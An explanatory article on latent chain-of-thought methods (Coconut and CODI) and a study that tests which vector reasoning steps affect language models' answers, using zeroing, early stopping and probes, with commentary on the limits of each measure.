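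*written step: next input = the input vector of the chosen token*

*Coconut step: next input = the last layer's activation at the current token*

When a model passes a step on as a vector, a value formed near the top of the network can return to the first layer without being converted into a word. The model first learns to write out its reasoning steps, and later stages of training replace more and more of them with vectors.

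CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the model's own written reasoning as a teacher. It trains the version that passes on vectors to give the correct answer and to match the written version's activations at chosen points in the reasoning. This is meant to compress the written steps into the vectors.

Researchers can't check vector steps by reading them, so they have to intervene on them. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervened on the steps in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3-4B. Each model took six vector steps before answering.

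To find out which steps affect a model's answer, researchers replaced one step's vector with zeros, had the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10–20% of their answers or more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10%. Some steps mattered more than others, and in several models a middle step mattered most. Coconut models were generally more sensitive to the change than CODI models, and weaker models more sensitive than stronger ones.

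The model may use a step even if its rate is low, because it can still read the question and the other five steps. Nor does a high rate show what the step encodes. The model would not normally receive zeros as input, although replacing the vector with an average gave a similar pattern in the two cases that Li and colleagues show. It would be more informative to swap one intermediate value for another and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

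Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affected the model's predictions at later steps. In models that reason in writing, the change mostly affected the next step. In the vector models, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early step directly to the last. A sequence of six vectors therefore may not be a six-stage calculation in which each stage builds on the one before.

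The researchers stopped the model after each step and made it answer, to see when the answer becomes available. On CommonsenseQA, the models needed only the first few steps to answer most of the questions they ever got right. On GSM8K, several models kept improving up to the sixth step. These curves count a question as solved once any stopping point gives the right answer, even if the model's answer later changes, so they can never fall. Some of the early successes on CommonsenseQA may also be lucky guesses, since each question has only five options.

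A vector could in principle keep several possible answers open, whereas a written step usually commits to one. Li and colleagues looked for this in yes-or-no questions from a dataset called StrategyQA. They ran each question several times with some randomness and kept those that produced both answers. At every step, they then estimated the probabilities of the two answers and recorded the smaller one:

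*score = min(P(yes), P(no))*

The score is near zero when one answer dominates and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are equally likely. It was low from the first step when computed from the model's own output probabilities. Scores from a separate probe on the step's vector were clearly higher and fell only at the last step. By this measure, the alternative answer kept more probability in CODI models than in Coconut models.

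Li and colleagues conclude that the output leans towards one answer early, while the vectors still contain support for the other. But a probe that can't distinguish the two answers will also give each about 50%, the highest possible score. A high score could therefore mean that the vector contains both answers or that it contains neither. To test this, one could look for a direction that favours "no" in runs that end in "no", then remove it from an early step in runs that end in "yes". If both answers are present, this should make "no" less likely, while removing a random direction of the same size should not.
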